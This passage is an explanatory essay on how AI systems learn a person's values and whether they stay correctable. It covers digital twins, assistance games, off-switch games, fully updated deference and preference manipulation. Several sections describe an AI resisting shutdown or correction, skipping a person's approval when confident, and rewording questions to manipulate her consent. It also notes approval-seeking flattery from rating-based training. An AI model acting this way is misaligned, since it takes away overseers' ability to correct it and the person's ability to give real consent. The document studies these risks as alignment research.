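Later results were more mixed. Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) collected answers to over 500 questions from 2,058 people and used them to build "digital twins", language models given one person's answers. The twins predicted held-back answers with about 72% accuracy, while people matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time. Tianyi Peng, Toubia and colleagues then tested such twins in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged about 0.2, and the twins were only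 slightly more accurate than the same language model with no information about the individual. The twins also tended to be too rational, which fits what Liu and colleagues found.

A copy can have high accuracy and a low correlation. Suppose 80% of people say yes to a question, and 85% repeat their first answer when asked again. A model that predicts yes for everyone is right 80% of the time. Dividing 80 by 85 gives a score of 94%, even though the model's predictions don't identify anyone who said no. Correlation across people is the stricter test, because a copy can pass it only by capturing how people differ.

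These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, so newer models or richer data may do better. One commenter on Wyeth's post reports surprisingly good results from describing a person in a very long prompt, but gives no measurements. Wyeth doubts that prompting or adjusting an existing language model would produce a copy that behaves like the person in unfamiliar situations.

Even a twin that predicted all of Joan's answers would have learned only her stated preferences. Its predictions would be no better a guide to what she values than her own answers are.

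To deliberate for her, the copy would also have to change its mind when she would, and for similar reasons. A table of how often each word follows another in Joan's messages would imitate her slightly, but it couldn't be used to work out what she would think after reflection. A language model contains much more, though it isn't clear how much of that reflects Joan. Researchers could test this by separately giving a person and her copy the same new arguments and comparing how their opinions changed. If Joan gave up crisps after a week of reading about diet, but her copy read the same material and went on defending them, its earlier success in predicting her answers would not be a reason to let it decide for her.

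## Checking and correcting the AI's picture of a person

An AI could study Joan's shopping, her brain scans or a copy of her whole brain and still be wrong about what she values. The harm depends largely on how the AI responds when she objects. It can recover from the mistake if it treats her objection as evidence about her values, but not if it treats the objection as another of her errors.

### Assistance games

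*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a framework, now called an assistance game, that gives an AI a reason to treat what people do as evidence of what they want. A human and a robot act in the same environment, and both are rewarded according to the human's reward function. Only the human knows this function, so the robot assigns probabilities to the possible functions and updates them as it observes what she does.

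In an assistance game, the robot aims to maximise the person's reward function, whatever that turns out to be. If it watches her fetch coffee every morning, it learns that she wants coffee. In passive IRL, a robot that watched the same routine might adopt her reward function as its own and try to get coffee for itself.

The human also has a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, she makes two items of office supplies, then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she considered only her own items, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, and the robot would then make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. She does better to make one of each, which is worth only 1 but shows the robot that she values them almost equally. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.04 on her own items and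 gains 3.2 on the robot's.

This works only if the robot knows that Joan may be teaching. It also assumes that she knows her own reward function and that it doesn't change. Someone who is still finding out which films she likes, as in the work of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, can't yet teach a robot those preferences. If Joan works out her preferences only when someone asks, she may have nothing to teach until then.

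Even with these assumptions, assistance games are hard to solve. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives exact solutions for a class of problems in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. That might suit a robot working out which cup someone is reaching for, but learning Joan's values would take longer. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly. In the long run, these methods guarantee about 63% of the reward that the best pair of policies would earn. No efficient method can guarantee more, unless a widely held assumption about the limits of computation is false, though particular assistants could do much better than that.

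### When an AI has a reason to ask

In the off-switch game, Robbie did better by asking Harriet before booking the hotel room, but this result assumes that she is never wrong about her own interests. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) also works out what happens when she is sometimes wrong.

Suppose Joan's assistant is considering signing a contract that would stop shops from selling her crisps for a year. The contract is worth +10 to her if she would endorse it on reflection and −20 if she wouldn't. The assistant thinks there is a 70% chance she would. Signing without asking her is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If Joan could veto the contract and never made a mistake, asking her first would be worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, because she would block it whenever it was bad for her.

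Now suppose Joan gives the wrong answer one time in five. She approves a good contract 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. Asking is then worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 = 4.4, which is still much better than not asking. The table shows how the comparison changes if the assistant becomes 99% sure that the contract is good.

| What the assistant does | Expected value if 70% sure | Expected value if 99% sure |
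|---|---|---|
| Signs without asking | 1 | 9.7 |
| Asks a Joan who never errs | 7 | 9.9 |
| Asks a Joan who errs one time in five | 4.4 | 7.88 |

At this error rate, the assistant stops asking once its confidence passes about 89%, so it doesn't ask when it is 99% confident. For asking to be worthwhile at 99%, Joan would have to make a mistake in fewer than about one in 50 decisions.

The calculation uses only the assistant's confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified. If contracts like this are really good for Joan only 70% of the time, the assistant gives up 3.4 each time it doesn't ask, while believing that it gains 1.82. So an AI that is convinced it has read Joan's values loses this reason to defer to her, even if it has misread them.

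Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a more general formula for an AI whose beliefs about the value of an action follow a bell curve:

incentive to ask = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × chance of correction

Here μ is the AI's best guess at the value, and σ² measures its uncertainty. Responsiveness is how much more likely the human is to approve an action, on average, when it is worth slightly more to her. The chance of correction is how likely she is to overrule the AI's best guess. The incentive shrinks as σ² shrinks. If her vetoes were unrelated to the action's value, responsiveness would be zero and the AI would have no reason to protect its off switch.

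An AI shouldn't always defer to a person. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But an AI with a mistaken picture of Joan may treat her like the toddler. An AI that models her errors is particularly prone to this. It needs to know that at nine in the evening she gives too little weight to tomorrow's discomfort, but it could then use that error to explain away anything she says at that hour.

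Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI produces most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. An overconfident AI is hard to correct, but designers can't solve this by making it as uncertain as possible, because an underconfident AI isn't much use. Asking also has to burden the person very little. When the assistant is 99% confident, asking Joan improves the result by only 0.2 even if she never errs, so the assistant would stop asking if the interruption itself made her worse off by 0.3.

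How an AI represents what it has learned also matters. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast the off-switch problem as a game of incomplete information. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that this version models an irrational human as someone who picks the worst option. In their version, the human errs mainly when two options are close in value, and the AI learns her utility function from her stated choices. They prove that the AI will leave its off switch alone only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about that function, which a standard neural network that outputs a single best estimate doesn't do.

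A badly designed question can also make someone look less reliable than she is. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon consider people who must choose between options they can't compare. If a form makes Joan choose between the job abroad and staying near her sister, she may pick the job on Monday and her sister on Thursday. The AI will interpret this as error, which weakens its reason to defer to her. The remedy is to let her say that she can't rank the two options.

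### When the AI knows what the person knows

These results assume that the human knows everything relevant that the AI does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a man wants to delete some files. He knows whether his computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and his assistant knows whether the deletion code is the old or the new kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

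| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the man should approve only when he has version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, which gives (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So it can be best for an assistant to bypass a human who is perfectly rational and shares its goal. Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information sometimes makes the AI defer less.

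They also prove that an AI that observes everything the human observes never needs to defer. An AI with Joan's upload would come close to meeting this condition, at least until she learned something new. But the proof assumes that the AI draws the right conclusions from its information, which an upload doesn't guarantee. An AI that had misinterpreted the upload could apply the same reasoning to itself and see no need to consult her.

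### Fully updated deference

In an assistance game, an AI has a reason to defer while it is uncertain about what people want, but it also has a reason to reduce that uncertainty. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that includes a short debate between Russell and Yudkowsky, explains it with an AI that thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples.

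Suppose an AI has three theories of what people want, and it starts making blue paperclips because one theory says they want those. A programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, which is good evidence that people don't want blue paperclips. If the AI picks one of the other two theories, it has a 50% chance of being right. It may do better by letting the programmer switch it off, since people would then pursue what they really want, but it could also prevent the shutdown, find out which of the two theories is true and act on it. If it expects to be able to do this later, it has a reason to resist now, while it is still uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already warned of this problem. The human's decision is the only source of information in their game, and they noted that an AI with other sources might disable its off switch and consult those instead.

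Russell replies that an AI could become certain that people want something as bad as paperclips only if its designers had given the truth a probability of zero at the start. Otherwise it would keep learning, act cautiously and ask permission. Continuing to observe people is also an action, so if it might do harm, for instance because the AI is blocking a railway line, the AI has a reason to ask about that too. He adds that an AI whose final picture of human values was 0.1% wrong might still give people 99.9% of what they could have had.

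Yudkowsky answers that an AI will stop learning when further evidence isn't worth the effort of getting it, even if it is still uncertain. He expects that by then, any rule for learning values that people currently know how to write will have settled on something disastrous. If somebody did find the right rule, the AI would do what people want, but if they left out a line when writing it, the AI still wouldn't let them correct it.

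The post's author thinks the disagreement depends on whether an AI could form a wrong picture of human values that nothing would correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem suggests that it could, even if it never gave the truth a probability of zero. Suppose the assistant starts out believing, at odds of 9 to 1, that Joan would be better off without crisps. It expects her to protest at nine in the evening either way, out of temptation if it is right or because she values crisps if it is wrong. Her protest therefore gives it no evidence about which is true, and the odds stay at 9 to 1.

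Skalse and Abate found that very mild mistakes about how people choose can lead to very large mistakes about their rewards. Russell's point about small errors is therefore not reassuring, since small mistakes about people may not lead to small losses. Russell still seems right that learning values is more promising than writing them all down, and Yudkowsky accepts that this is progress. The two disagree about whether learning values also gives people a way to stop an AI that has learned the wrong ones.

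*The Veto Variable* (2026) is pessimistic about correcting an AI's picture of a person. It cites Ryan Carey's finding that an AI in an assistance game can still resist correction if it starts with the wrong beliefs about how rational people are or what they value. It also conjectures that AI systems will usually treat their goals as settled and human intervention as interference. It offers no theorem for this conjecture and acknowledges rival views.

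### Making deference a rule

If an AI's uncertainty may not last, its designers can make deference a goal in its own right. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of success at a task could make up for disobeying it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an AI five separate goals, ranked in this order: wait for human approval, keep its off switch working, say only true things, avoid irreversible effects, and do its task well. The weights on these goals are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for failing to wait. Nayebi proves that, in the single-decision version of the game, such an AI always waits, however unreliable the human is and however sure the AI is about her values.

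Nayebi also proves that being correctable and being beneficial are logically independent. An AI could always wait for permission and still do harm because the person keeps approving harmful things, or it could do a great deal of good while never letting anyone stop it. Waiting guarantees that the person is no worse off on average only if, among other conditions, she vetoes every action she has reason to think is worse than doing nothing, a condition Joan doesn't meet at nine in the evening.

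The contract example shows when such a rule is worth having. If the assistant's 99% confidence is justified, making it ask leaves Joan 1.82 worse off each time. If the true figure is 70%, asking leaves her 3.4 better off. The rule is therefore worth having if the true figure is 70% in more than about 35% of the cases where the assistant is 99% confident. If she would lose 200 from a bad contract instead of 20, that threshold falls below 1%. So it makes sense to require approval mainly for actions that could go very badly wrong, and not for routine ones such as buying milk.

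### Changing the preferences it measures

Even an AI that always asks people what they want can affect the answer by changing their wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user with health problems who tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later asks it for fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health instead of encouraging her to eat well. She would end up truly satisfied, although she might have been horrified if she had known this would happen.

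An AI's influence on a person's values can be modelled with a Markov decision process in which the reward function can change, including through the AI's actions. In one example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores this exposure at −100, but if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, he scores further exposure at +100. An AI that adds up Bob's scores as they occur gets −100, then +100 twice, so by the third step it has a total of +100 from converting him. No strategy is best by both Bob's original standards and his standards after conversion.

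Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which reactions should count, and find problems with all of them.

| Whose judgement the AI tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards the AI for making her easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores what she wanted before the AI influenced her |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in views that she would have outgrown |
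| That of the person she would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping her to improve on that, and can still reward harmful influence |
| The person's at each moment, but without changing how she develops | May prevent the AI from doing much at all |
| Her immediate reaction only | Still rewards quick influence, such as clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| That of one version of her that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the version |
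| That of every version she could become, all of whom must prefer the AI's help to none | May allow the AI to do nothing |

Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition and the attempts to correct for biases both rely on a version of the person that the designers consider correct. Carroll and colleagues show that relying on such a version can still lead an AI to influence the person away from it. They adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he was.

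The same mathematical model can describe both Bob's conversion and a good education. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with exactly the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. For example, a student might dislike mathematics, then come to love it and be glad that somebody insisted on it. Calling one change manipulation and the other teaching requires a normative assumption about which influences are legitimate.

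Real systems already have some of these incentives. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning typically add up clicks or other engagement as it happens, which amounts to satisfying the person at each moment. Developers who train chatbots on ratings collect them after the rater has read the answer, so the training can reward a chatbot for winning the rater over, as happened with GPT-4o's flattery. This is good evidence that training on feedback can produce systems that seek approval, but much weaker evidence that such systems have changed what their users value, because showing that would require measuring users' values before and after they used the system.

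Planning further ahead helps a system avoid some kinds of influence. Clickbait gets an immediate response but makes people trust the recommendations less, and avoiding it was one reason YouTube explored training over longer periods. But a system that plans over longer periods can also benefit from slower kinds of influence, such as turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

### Disputing, checking and agreeing to a reading

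Joan can usually argue with an AI that infers her values from her behaviour. If it sees her eat fruit while her sister is staying and concludes that she prefers fruit, she can explain that she was leaving the last packet of crisps for her sister. She can also give the AI new evidence by behaving differently.

Joan would find it harder to dispute a reading of her upload. If the AI reports that a pattern in the copy shows she doesn't care about keeping her resolutions, she can't examine the pattern herself, and the AI may already have predicted from the copy that she would deny it. She could test the finding if the AI had to turn it into a prediction, such as that she will be glad after a month without crisps. This works only for things she can try and then undo, and her being glad would prove little if the AI had spent the month persuading her.

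Outsiders can also check an inference from behaviour more easily than a reading of the mind. An auditor could rerun the analysis of Joan's snacks with different assumptions about how much weight she gives to tomorrow, and warn her that the conclusion depends on a number nobody has measured well. To audit a reading of her upload, someone would have to check both that the copy is faithful and that the AI has interpreted it correctly. That would probably mean giving the auditor access to Joan's memories and her opinions of the people in them, such as her sister, who may not have agreed to this.

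It would be hard for Joan to give meaningful consent. Freezing and slicing a brain destroys it, so she would have to agree before anyone could tell her what the scan revealed, and she couldn't withdraw her consent afterwards. Her copy could object, but whoever ran the copy could ignore it. Even if the scan left her unharmed, she might not be able to take it back. Once other people have a complete recording of her brain, better methods may extract things that nobody could extract when she agreed. Shopping records can also spread beyond her control, but she can stop adding to them, and old ones gradually become less useful for predicting what she will do.

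The more accurate an AI's model of Joan is, the more easily the AI can manipulate her. Suppose a rule forces the assistant to ask her before signing the contract. It could test a thousand ways of asking on its model of her and use the one most likely to get a yes. If it is 99% confident that the contract is good, it expects a value of 9.7 if she is sure to agree and 7.88 if she answers in her usual way, so it has a reason to do this even though it means to help her. It would be obeying the rule, but her approval would no longer protect her. If the contract really had only a 70% chance of being good, asking in this way would be worth 1, the same as signing without asking.

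Nayebi's requirement of truthfulness wouldn't prevent this by itself, because it tests whether each statement is true, and a one-sided selection of true statements would pass. A better safeguard might be to have someone else write the question and keep the copy away from the system that asks it. Behavioural data poses the same problem on a smaller scale. An assistant that knows only Joan's shopping habits can work out that nine in the evening is a good time to offer her crisps.

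Lawmakers have begun to protect information about the brain. In 2021, Chile amended its constitution to require that the law protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which covers mental privacy and informed consent but isn't legally binding.

In 2024, California added neural data to the sensitive information covered by its consumer privacy law. The definition includes measurements of a person's nervous system but excludes anything a company infers from other data. Joan's brain recordings would therefore count as neural data, while a profile of her values based on her shopping wouldn't, even if it revealed more about her. The law still treats such a profile as personal information, and it gives people the right to have inaccurate personal information corrected. This would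 help Joan if a company had recorded the wrong number of packets of crisps, but much less if she and the company disagreed about whether she really wants them, since neither could easily prove the other wrong.
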